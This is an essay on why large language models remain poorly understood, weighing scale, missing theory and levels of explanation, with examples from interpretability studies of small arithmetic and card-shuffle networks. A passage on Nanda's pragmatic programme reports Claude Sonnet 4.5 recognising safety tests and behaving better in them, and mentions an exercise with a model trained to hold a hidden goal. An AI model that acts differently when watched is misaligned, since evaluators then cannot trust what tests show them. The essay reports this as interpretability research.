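Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), calls people's lack of understanding of their own AI systems "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology." Amodei co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He writes that a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it chose one word over another, or why it made a mistake. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built.

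People have used machines before they had a theory of them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, but Sadi Carnot didn't publish the analysis of heat and work that founded thermodynamics until 1824. For over a century, engineers improved steam engines without knowing what limited their efficiency. But they knew what the parts did. Cold water condensed the steam in the cylinder, and the pressure of the air outside pushed the piston down. In Bushnaq's terms, they had the engine but lacked the general theory.

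Aspirin is a closer match. Bayer began selling it in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain and inflammation until 1971, when John Vane discovered that it stops the body from making certain signalling chemicals. The difference is that aspirin's unknown mechanism was in the human body, which nobody had manufactured, while a language model's is in the product itself.

Bakers and brewers relied on yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and the mechanism they didn't understand was in the thing they cultivated. Amodei's own comparison is with a plant or a colony of bacteria. So his claim seems right about machines but wrong about technology as a whole. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* made a stronger version of the claim, that leading companies had never before set up whole divisions to understand what they had created. That seems false as stated, because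 drug companies have long employed departments of pharmacologists to study how their own products act.

Amodei weakens his claim in a footnote, where he lists economies, snowflakes, human evolution and the development of the brain as systems that people understand at the level of principles but not in detail. If language models belong on that list, people already understand their principles and lack only the details, which is close to the scale view. Some of his figures also support that view. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Yet he also says that people understand the mechanisms poorly, and that research stalled until Anthropic and others realised that sparse autoencoders could separate concepts mixed together by superposition. Before then, a larger staff would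 not have helped much.

Steam and aspirin show that an explanation can come very late, and that it can be much shorter than a catalogue of the things it explains, since a few laws of thermodynamics cover every heat engine. They are weak evidence that an explanation will eventually be found, because people who look for precedents tend to remember the cases in which one was.

### The missing theory of learning

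Bushnaq wants to know how a trained model does what it does. Thermodynamics corresponds to a different kind of knowledge, which would explain why training finds such models at all when it starts from random numbers and makes only small adjustments to reduce error.

In *All of Lucius Bushnaq's Comments + Replies*, Bushnaq was surprised that so many people who work in machine learning apparently credit the success of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) to the universal approximation theorem. Roughly, the theorem is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. This means that suitable weights exist, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find them, or that a network which fits its training text will do well on new text. A large enough table of stored answers can also fit any set of examples, but it can't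 answer a question that isn't in the table.

Older theories of learning offered guarantees about how well simpler models would perform on new data. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks learn and generalise better than these theories can guarantee or explain. Engineers still find most training methods by trial and error, and no unified framework explains why or how the networks work. Yet Simon and colleagues write that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*".

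They use "opacity" to mean that something is hidden, and nothing in training is hidden, as Stein and Raidl also acknowledge. There is no theory of training yet because the architecture, data, objective and update rule interact in complicated ways, and without a theory people don't understand it. Someone can therefore hold the scale view about the cause and the missing-knowledge view about the result. Simon and colleagues bet that simple regularities underlie the complexity, and they point to five kinds of work in which some have begun to appear.

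Some simplified networks can be solved exactly. A deep linear network only multiplies and adds, without the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Take its smallest version, two weights a and b in a row, which must learn to multiply their input by a target s. If they start out equal and the steps are tiny, the product u = a × b changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

when the inputs have an average square of 1. Under suitable assumptions, a larger linear network learns each pattern in its data separately by an equation of this kind, with s as the strength of the pattern. With a strong pattern (s = 3) and a weak one (s = 1), both starting at u = 0.001, the network has learned the following share of each:

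| Time | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network learns the strong pattern almost completely before it makes much progress on the weak one. Nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones. The equation is a continuous version of the population formula that Stein and Raidl use to illustrate chaos, but here its behavior is orderly and predictable.

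Other results come from imagining a network with infinitely many neurons per layer, much as physicists derive the gas laws by imagining infinitely many molecules. They show that networks can learn in two different ways. In one experiment, a network of 200 neurons learned to imitate a network of three. When the experimenters multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the directions that the three neurons used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. Someone inspecting the first network would find traces of the three neurons, but in the second they would find little except the random starting values. Whether a network contains a tidy mechanism can therefore depend on a setting unrelated to its size.

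Researchers have also found simple laws by measurement. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's average loss to its size, data and computing power. Another concerns how sharply the loss curves. If the loss is ½cw² for a single weight w, where c is the curvature, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by (1 − ηc), where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, and w goes from 1 to −0.5 to 0.25, shrinking towards zero. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and w grows in size without limit. The boundary is a curvature of 2/η, here 20. When engineers train a network on all of its data at every step, the curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and then hovers there, without training diverging. Theorists can explain the hovering by the oscillations of the weights, which push them towards flatter regions, but they don't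 yet have a quantitative explanation of the climb for realistic networks.

Theory has also made it easier to choose training settings. The best learning rate usually falls as a model gets wider, so engineers can't simply find it on a small, cheap model and use it on a large one. Researchers used the mathematics of infinitely wide networks to work out how to rescale the starting weights and learning rates to fix this, and in tests on language models the best setting then stayed nearly the same at every width. Real models are far from infinitely wide, and the theory doesn't fully account for how well the method works on them.

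The last kind of evidence is that different networks develop similar internal representations. As language models improve, their representations become more similar to those of models trained on images. If the convergence is real, the explanation may lie in something all these systems share, perhaps the structure of the world their data describes. Simon and colleagues caution that recent work found the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

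Each of these results replaces a lot of detail with a short description, which suggests that some things about a large network can be compressed. But the results describe averages, trends and settings, and don't explain how a model writes, for example, a line of verse that scans.

Simon and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanism is missing, but they disagree with sceptics about the prospects for a theory. They grant that building up from the primitive objects theorists now study to a language model will take considerable time, but reply that partial theories are already useful to engineers. They answer the objection that researchers have tried for decades and failed by pointing out that deep learning's practical success is recent, that the field has grown, and that major sciences usually took decades too. Some people think the field really needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues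 want that as well as a theory of learning, because no method can learn from completely arbitrary data, so networks must be exploiting some structure in text and images that nobody has adequately described.

They also consider the objection that AI will work all this out before people do. They think it more likely that human scientists will make the breakthroughs with AI's help, and that people who have to oversee AI will need a theory they can read. The second point seems stronger, because the first is a guess about how fast AI will improve.

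### How the two gaps are related

Either gap could close while the other stayed open. William Harvey described the circulation of the blood in 1628, 231 years before Darwin published a theory of how hearts came to exist. Someone might rewrite GPT-4 as readable code without knowing why training produced that code, or predict exactly how fast a network learns without knowing how it rhymes. Simon and colleagues say their theory will be too low-level to settle questions of meaning by itself. They leave those questions to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology, and compare their own work to physics.

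Each kind of knowledge would still help with the other. Interpretability researchers generally assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that circuits have identifiable locations. With a theory of training, they could predict when these assumptions hold.

Bushnaq gives an example in which the usual idea of a feature may be at fault. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals in a 50-dimensional space, with 50 directions for attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is then a sum of attributes, each at the right strength. One later part of the model might use "elephant" to recall a fact about elephants, while another uses "big". Tools such as sparse autoencoders are meant to write the activations as a sum of features. But "elephant" alone accounts for all of these activations, and so do its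 attributes together, so a sum that included both at full strength would be twice the actual activations. Some people disagreed, arguing that if "elephant" is nothing more than its attributes, the model has no separate notion of an elephant.

More computing power won't settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about what should count as a feature. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition of features among their open problems. This is better evidence for the missing-knowledge view than Bushnaq's bafflement, because it points to a specific concept that people use every day but haven't managed to define.

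### The case for understanding all of it

Leo Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should aim to understand neural networks completely. Gao works on interpretability at OpenAI but presents this as his personal opinion. He compares studying a model's outward behaviour to fixing a program by having it print a few values as it runs. Each attempt yields a small clue, which can be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer stop the program and look inside, often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI to be very different from today's, so a fix found by trial and error may stop working without warning. People who know why the fix works are more likely to foresee the failure.

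Gao thinks progress can be measured even though nobody has a rigorous definition of full understanding. For example, researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values that their explanation of the feature predicts, then check whether the model still works as well. He says every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker tests and try to work up to stricter ones.

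As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. This made more than 1,500 channels in total, and the explanation left out the neurons. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand the result fully in a day. However, these circuits come from new models trained to have few connections. Gao guesses that the method can be extended to existing models.

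Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of mechanistic interpretability, told Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious version is probably dead because the technical and practical barriers are too great to overcome in time. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, is still pursuing that version. *Returning to ARC*, by its executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do and use them to detect and correct dangerous behaviour.

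According to one reply to Gao, full understanding is impossible in principle. The reply shares Lillicrap and Kording's view that a model takes in too much of the world's detail for any person to hold. Looking up the relevant part for each question wouldn't be enough either, because being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee, but much less of one for Bushnaq, who would be content with the kind of understanding people had of combustion engines long before they could guarantee that a particular car would start.

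Gao says full understanding might not be possible. His more immediate goal is a readable model about as capable as GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018. Such a model would come close to passing Bushnaq's test, although an optimiser would have set its weights. People could learn from it how one model produces English, but they would still have to find out whether GPT-4 does it the same way.

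## The view that the answer depends on the level of explanation

Gao wants to understand a network completely, while Bushnaq would accept a rough sketch of how a program could talk. People who hold the levels view think both goals are reasonable, but that neither alone defines what it means to understand GPT-4. A chip designer and a doctor who is deciding whether to trust a chatbot's advice want to know different things about the same model, and one may have a good answer while the other has none.

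### Marr's three levels

David Marr, whose work Creel drew on to distinguish kinds of transparency, thought that understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level concerns the procedure it follows and how it represents information. The implementation level concerns how that procedure is physically carried out.

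One of his examples was a cash register. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that we know the register's task is arithmetic from what shoppers expect, such as a total that doesn't depend on the order of the items. The procedure might be to add the digits from the right and carry, which both chips and metal gears can do. Someone repairing the register needs to know about the chips or gears, but the shop's accountant doesn't.

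Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

The hardware that runs a large language model is well understood. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that computers consist of logic gates that follow simple rules, and that the model's software specifies exactly which matrices to multiply.

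Engineers also chose the training objective, so in one sense they know what problem the model solves. But they didn't specify that it should learn geography, and Keller and Eisenmann note that people fail to predict many abilities from the objective, the data and the architecture. Still, knowing the objective can help people predict how a model will behave. Ku and colleagues describe a study by McCoy and others, who reasoned, without looking inside the model, that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where this shouldn't matter. They asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 and 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

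The procedure is harder to establish. A model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could use a stored link from Dallas to Austin, or it could work out the state first, and the answer would be the same. Researchers at Anthropic traced which features influenced which others and found an intermediate step, Texas, between Dallas and Austin. According to Keller and Eisenmann, such tracing takes a lot of manual labelling and works only for some kinds of prompt, partly because people can't interpret all the features. For most answers, researchers don't have even an outline of the procedure.

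Researchers draw the levels differently. Keller and Eisenmann place circuits at the algorithmic level, while Ku and colleagues place them at the implementation level and add that the distinction between the two is less clear in neural networks. How well people understand the implementation level depends on what it includes. They understand it very well if it means the chips, but mostly don't if it means the way neurons carry out a procedure. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, splits the implementation level into three.

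In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) split the algorithmic level in two because finding out what a model represents differs from finding out how it uses those representations. Keller and Eisenmann describe an experiment that shows the difference. Researchers trained a simple classifier on activations from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, to tell true statements from false ones, which it did with 94 per cent accuracy. Information about truth is therefore present midway through the model, but the classifier does not show how the later layers use it or why the model sometimes produces a falsehood anyway.

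### Predicting people without neuroscience

If a friend says she will meet you at the station at six, you expect to find her there. You know nothing about her neurons, but you assume that she wants to meet you and believes that six is the time. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a system as an agent with beliefs and desires, works out what a rational agent would do in its position, and expects it to do that.

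Dennett applied the idea to chess computers as well as people. In principle, an engineer could predict the computer's next move from the physics of its circuits, and a programmer could from its code. Its opponent doesn't have time to do either, and does better to assume that the computer "wants" to win and will find a good move.

In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, Dennett connected this to compression. On his account, a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a complete listing of the data, even if the description gets a few details wrong. The prediction about your friend takes one sentence, while the complete listing would cover billions of neurons.

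Most people who use chatbots take the intentional stance towards them without having heard of it, and it often works well. It would have given the wrong prediction for GPT-4 and the lists, because a rational agent that can count thirty letters can count twenty-nine. Thinking about the training objective gave the right one. Even when the stance works, it doesn't supply what Bushnaq wants, just as knowing that a friend is punctual doesn't explain how a brain keeps an appointment.

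### Methods from the life sciences

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, think that people should study a sufficiently complex AI system as biologists study an organism. They also hold, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* does, that opacity depends on who is asking, so the same model can be opaque to its developer and clear enough to one of its users.

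Their example of a gap that ordinary testing missed comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text. If someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A tool that highlights the influential parts of an image would have pointed to the label without explaining why it outweighed the apple. Researchers who examined CLIP's neurons found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This explained the mistake and made others like it easy to predict.

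Kästner and Crook's main case is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. The researchers generated the image that activated each neuron in the early layers most strongly, and sorted the neurons into families, such as those for lines and those for curves. They then traced the connections leading into the curve neurons. To check that these neurons didn't respond only to particular curved objects, they tried artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons still responded. Finally, one of them set the weights of a curve detector by hand, copying the structure they thought they had found. The handmade detector responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

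With that last step, the researchers passed a small version of Bushnaq's test. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. It combines simple edge filters into lines and rough curves, then combines those into curves.

Kästner and Crook use the example of curves against both of the other views. They argue that a model with 175 billion weights need not be too complex to understand, because a single pattern can involve many weights and recur in many places, so nobody has to inspect the weights one at a time. They answer the worry that we lack the right concepts by arguing that inventing concepts is an ordinary part of science. Both replies are reasonable, but curves are an easy case because everyone already had the concept of a curve. We may have no such familiar concept for whatever lets a model write a line of verse that scans.

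Kästner and Crook only partly hold the levels view. They think safety requires knowing how a whole system works, which brings them closer to Gao. Rabiza (2026) is less demanding in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*. He writes that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms, and that people's interests and practical needs determine where an explanation stops. A cardiologist can treat a heart valve as a basic part, although a cell biologist wouldn't.

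### Whether the model matches the world

Scientists also use neural networks to learn about other things, such as diseases. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2019) argues that the main obstacle to this is a lack of evidence for the link between the network and the thing it is about, rather than the network's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty.

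One of Sullivan's examples is a model that predicts illnesses, including schizophrenia and severe diabetes, more accurately than its competitors. Suppose it relied largely on how often people had seen a doctor. Psychiatrists might then learn nothing from it about the causes of schizophrenia, even if they read all its weights. They would need to study patients. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) summarises Sullivan's position as being that, until scientists reduce the link uncertainty, the model offers only a "how-possibly" explanation, an account of how the phenomenon might come about.

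The argument also applies to a linguist who hopes to learn from a language model how children acquire grammar, since the linguist would need evidence that children learn in a similar way. But it doesn't help Bushnaq, who wants to understand the model itself. The two kinds of understanding also aren't fully separate. To find out whether the medical model relies on visits to the doctor, someone has to examine the model or experiment on it. Sullivan allows for something like this in a later article, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, where she separates the external problem of checking a model against the world from the internal problem of the model's own transparency. She argues that people should demand more checking and more transparency when a mistake could do more harm.

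### Partial understanding, checked on a task

Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind built a research programme on the idea that understanding serves a purpose. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the end of 2025, they announced that they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now start with a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choose a "proxy task" on a current model to measure their progress, and try the simplest methods first.

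Their leading example comes from Anthropic's usual safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Researchers compared its activations on one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

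The method worked even though the researchers had a very incomplete picture of what was going on inside Sonnet 4.5. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had worked on for years, did no better. But the example also shows a limit of partial understanding. Nanda's team say that a core difficulty in this kind of work is checking that a change in behaviour isn't just a side effect of tampering with the activations. Researchers would need to know more about the mechanism to find out whether part of the 8 per cent was such a side effect.

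Critics think the programme gives up too much. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader asked people to imagine that Newton or Darwin had to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them, and could consider only plans that would pay off within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that once researchers have a score to raise, they pursue it at the expense of understanding.

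Nanda's team at Google DeepMind answers that a task can itself test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. Success is hard to fake, which supports the team's answer up to a point. But researchers can find a hidden goal without learning how the model forms a sentence, a limitation the team would probably accept.

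### The objection that this only multiplies the question

A critic can accept this account of levels and still ask, at each of the three, whether people lack time or knowledge. The original question would then become three unanswered questions.

On the levels view, the answer varies by level. At the level of hardware, people already know all they need to about the chips to answer the question about Dallas. At the level of procedure, part of the problem is a lack of time, because labelling features by hand takes a lot of labour. But some features make no sense to anyone who looks at them, possibly because people lack the right concepts. At the level of the task, people know the objective but not why pursuing it should produce knowledge of state capitals, and explaining that would require a theory of learning that is still missing. So "the model is just too big" and "nobody knows how it works"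 are both too sweeping.

A stronger reply is that the same obstacle can look like scale or ignorance, depending on which concepts a person brings and hence on the level at which they describe the network. Someone who looked at the curve circuit without the concept of a curve detector would see 50,000 numbers and complain about the volume, although a person with that concept could describe the circuit in a few sentences.

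This reply helps the missing-knowledge view at least as much, because the concept made the difference. The critic also still has a good point about the algorithmic level, where the scale view and the missing-knowledge view mainly disagree. Davies and Khakzar observe that without some way to interpret a trained network, Marr's scheme applies to it only trivially, with the whole calculation as the algorithm. The scheme identifies the level at which an explanation is needed, but researchers still have to find that explanation.

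People could also cheat by choosing a level at which they happen to do well and claiming to understand the model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and propose judging each division by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. This prevents cheating if people state their purpose first. "It predicts the next token" is then a fine explanation of why GPT-4 miscounted 29 letters, but useless for explaining how it rhymes. Once someone has asked about rhyming, though, whether the obstacle is volume or missing concepts is a factual question that only research on models can settle.

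### What each view leads one to expect

The three views lead to different expectations about evidence. The table uses the version of the scale view on which there are too many steps. Another version holds that large models have no short description, in which case brief explanations of them would keep failing in unusual cases.

| | Scale view | Missing-knowledge view | Levels view |
|---|---|---|---|
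| Small networks | A patient person can fully explain a network with a few thousand weights. | Some small networks remain puzzling after people have checked every step. | People can answer some questions about a small network, such as what procedure it follows, but not others, such as why training found it. |
| Large models | The share of behaviour that people can explain grows steadily with labour and computing power. | Progress stalls until someone finds a new concept, and then jumps. | People have good accounts for some purposes and almost none for others. |
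| Methods | Methods that work on small networks also work on large ones, at a higher cost. | Methods fail on small networks too, and more computing power doesn't fix them. | A method can fail at one task and succeed at another on the same model. |
| Prediction | People can foresee a model's answer only through a calculation about as long as running it. | People often can't foresee behaviour now, but with the right theory they could, without running the model. | People can foresee some behaviour from the training objective or from the model's apparent aims, and need its internals for the rest. |

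Some results would be consistent with more than one view. A method that fails on a large model might need more computing power or a better idea, and researchers have to try it on a small model to tell which. The levels view is the hardest to refute, because it fits almost any mixture of success and failure. But it does imply that people can do well at one level without first succeeding at the level below. It would be evidence against the view if nobody could reliably predict or correct a model's behaviour without first working out its full mechanism.

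## Are very small networks understood?

Researchers have explained some very small networks well, but others have been hard to explain even after years of work or have turned out to need more than one explanation. If size were the only obstacle, a network small enough to work through by hand should be easy to understand.

### Adding on a clock face

The best-known success is *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture that language models use, to add modulo 113. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around as hours do. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. The network has about 226,000 weights. After training on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, it got nearly all the others right too.

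Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents each number as an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock.

The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine. The number 10 is (0.5, −0.87) and 3 is (0, 1). School trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

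cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and this point. The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 12 and 2, and −1 for 7, which is directly opposite.

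With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so a neighbour of the right answer would score 0.998, nearly as high as the right answer itself. The network separates their scores more widely by using five circles at once. On one of them, each number is 14 places further round than the one before it, and on the others it is 35, 41, 42 or 52 places further.

| Places per number | Angle between neighbours | Score of the right answer | Score of an answer that is 1 too high |
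|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 45° | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 112° | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 131° | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 134° | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 166° | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | | 5 | −1.97 |

The real network weights the circles somewhat unequally, but all five scores still reach their maximum together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, it did much worse. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest was apparently not helping. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons roughly follow a simple formula with a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values did not change the network's accuracy.

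The account also helped explain a puzzle called grokking. The network soon got its training sums right but failed on new ones for about 10,000 passes through the data, and then improved abruptly. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could see the circuit forming gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400. The abrupt improvement came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

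A couple of lines of trigonometry thus account for most of what 226,000 weights do, which most people would call understanding. But *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues hadn't explained how the layer of neurons produces the values the method needs. It argues that the neurons together approximate an integral, much as adding up thin strips approximates the area under a curve.

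### Adding by cutting a pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that some of them use a different method. These networks also put the numbers on circles, but they average the two points instead of adding the angles.

On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is also at 15°, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 is in the opposite direction, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

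The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although their sums are different. No two of 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the network makes up for this by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one such network to a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4 per cent, and with six, all of them.

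The two methods can also be distinguished from a network's outputs alone. A network that uses the pizza method should be less confident when its two inputs are nearly opposite, while one that uses the clock method should not. For this network, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each of three circles, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula.

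Zhong and colleagues could also say fairly well when each method appears. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible. The pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons produce easily. As the researchers reduced attention, the networks switched sharply from the clock method to the pizza method.

But most of their networks didn't clearly use either method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them for later study. Their criterion for a circle was strict, so some of these networks may have narrowly missed it. Still, a reader who knew only the clock method would have believed that addition in small transformers was a solved problem.

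*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza are two versions of one more abstract method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, any whole number below 35 can be identified from its remainders when divided by 5 and by 7. For example, only 17 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. Each cluster of neurons in these networks does something similar but approximate. It narrows down the possible answers, and the clusters together identify one. If this is right, two networks can use the same method at one level of description and different methods at the level below, as people who hold the levels view would expect.

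### Two explanations of one network

Shuffles of five cards can be combined much as numbers can be added: doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120 possible shuffles. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and the hours on a clock form a simpler one.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one layer of neurons to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. They explained how it does this by extending the clock method. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a small square table of numbers, and multiplying two such matrices gives the matrix for both rotations together. Shuffles can be written as matrices in the same way. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up a matrix for each shuffle, multiplies the two and picks the answer that best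 fits the product. Scores predicted this way explained 85 per cent of the variation in the network's actual scores, and removing the other 15 per cent did not make the network perform worse.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the same experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where the matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. In their account, many neurons check whether a particular card has landed in a particular place.

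Suppose a neuron checks whether the ace ends up on top after two shuffles. The first shuffle moves the ace to one of five places, and the second takes its top card from one of five places. The ace ends up on top only if these places are the same. Each place has its own number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), and the neuron receives the number for the place where the ace went minus the number for the place that supplies the top card. If the result isn't zero, the places differ and the network can rule out the ace being on top. Checking all 25 combinations of a card and a place identifies the combined shuffle.

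Stander and colleagues supported this by changing how the neurons handle negative sums. Each neuron normally replaces a negative sum with zero, so it can't distinguish some mismatches from a match. When they made the neurons drop the minus sign instead, the network's loss fell. This makes sense if −4 and 4 both mean that the places differ. They say the matrix account doesn't predict this drop.

So two competent teams studied the same kind of network and disagreed about what it does, even though they had full access to its weights and it had only 14,400 possible inputs. Both teams had also altered their networks and got the results they expected. A lack of time or computing power probably didn't cause the disagreement, and researchers needed a stricter way to test an explanation.

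### Turning explanations into proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a way to test an explanation of a network. The researcher turns the explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The simplest program doesn't use the explanation and tries every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a long time. A correct explanation lets the program skip most of this work. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the program has to use the worst case, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. A good explanation gives a short calculation and a high guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it assesses accuracy and simplicity together.

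Gross and colleagues tried it on 151 transformers that each find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has about 8,300 weights, one attention head and no neurons. On average, they give the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

Attention in these networks gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, and the network copies the number with the most weight. If the input is 5, 12, 17 and 20, 20 gets about 41 times as much weight as 17 and about 98 per cent of the total.

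Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use this explanation to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off:

| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separates the network into parts and checks each part exhaustively | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Uses more of the explanation to shorten the checks | 2 million | 70.2% |

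The middle proof takes about four million times less work than brute force and loses less than five percentage points, so the explanation it is based on must capture something real. But the shortest of the three proofs loses nearly 30 points, even though the network's method can be described in one sentence.

The main obstacle is small errors that have no visible structure. Suppose ten parts of a network each raise or lower the right answer's score by 0.1, and nobody knows which. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and a right answer that leads by 0.7 would lose its lead only about once in a hundred times. But someone writing a proof can't assume that the signs are random. All ten errors might lower the score, for a total of 1, which is more than the lead, so the proof can't guarantee that the right answer wins. The gap between the likely total error and the worst possible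 one grows with the number of parts.

These leftovers may follow a pattern that nobody has recognised, or they may be accidents of training that can only be described by listing them. The proofs don't establish which is true, but they show how much a neat explanation can leave out about a network that almost never makes a mistake.

### A third explanation of the shuffles

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the test to the dispute about shuffles. They trained 100 networks on the five-card task. The proof they built from Stander and colleagues' account could not guarantee an accuracy above 0 per cent for any of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from Chughtai and colleagues' account either. That account doesn't explain how the neurons do the multiplication.

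Wu and colleagues re-examined the weights and noticed a structure that both teams had missed. For five cards, the main matrices act on five arrows spread evenly in four-dimensional space. A shuffle's matrix rearranges the arrows just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. (For four cards, the four arrows point to the corners of a tetrahedron.) The network has neurons for each pair of arrows. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw traces of matrices and Stander and colleagues saw neurons that respond to the position of a card.

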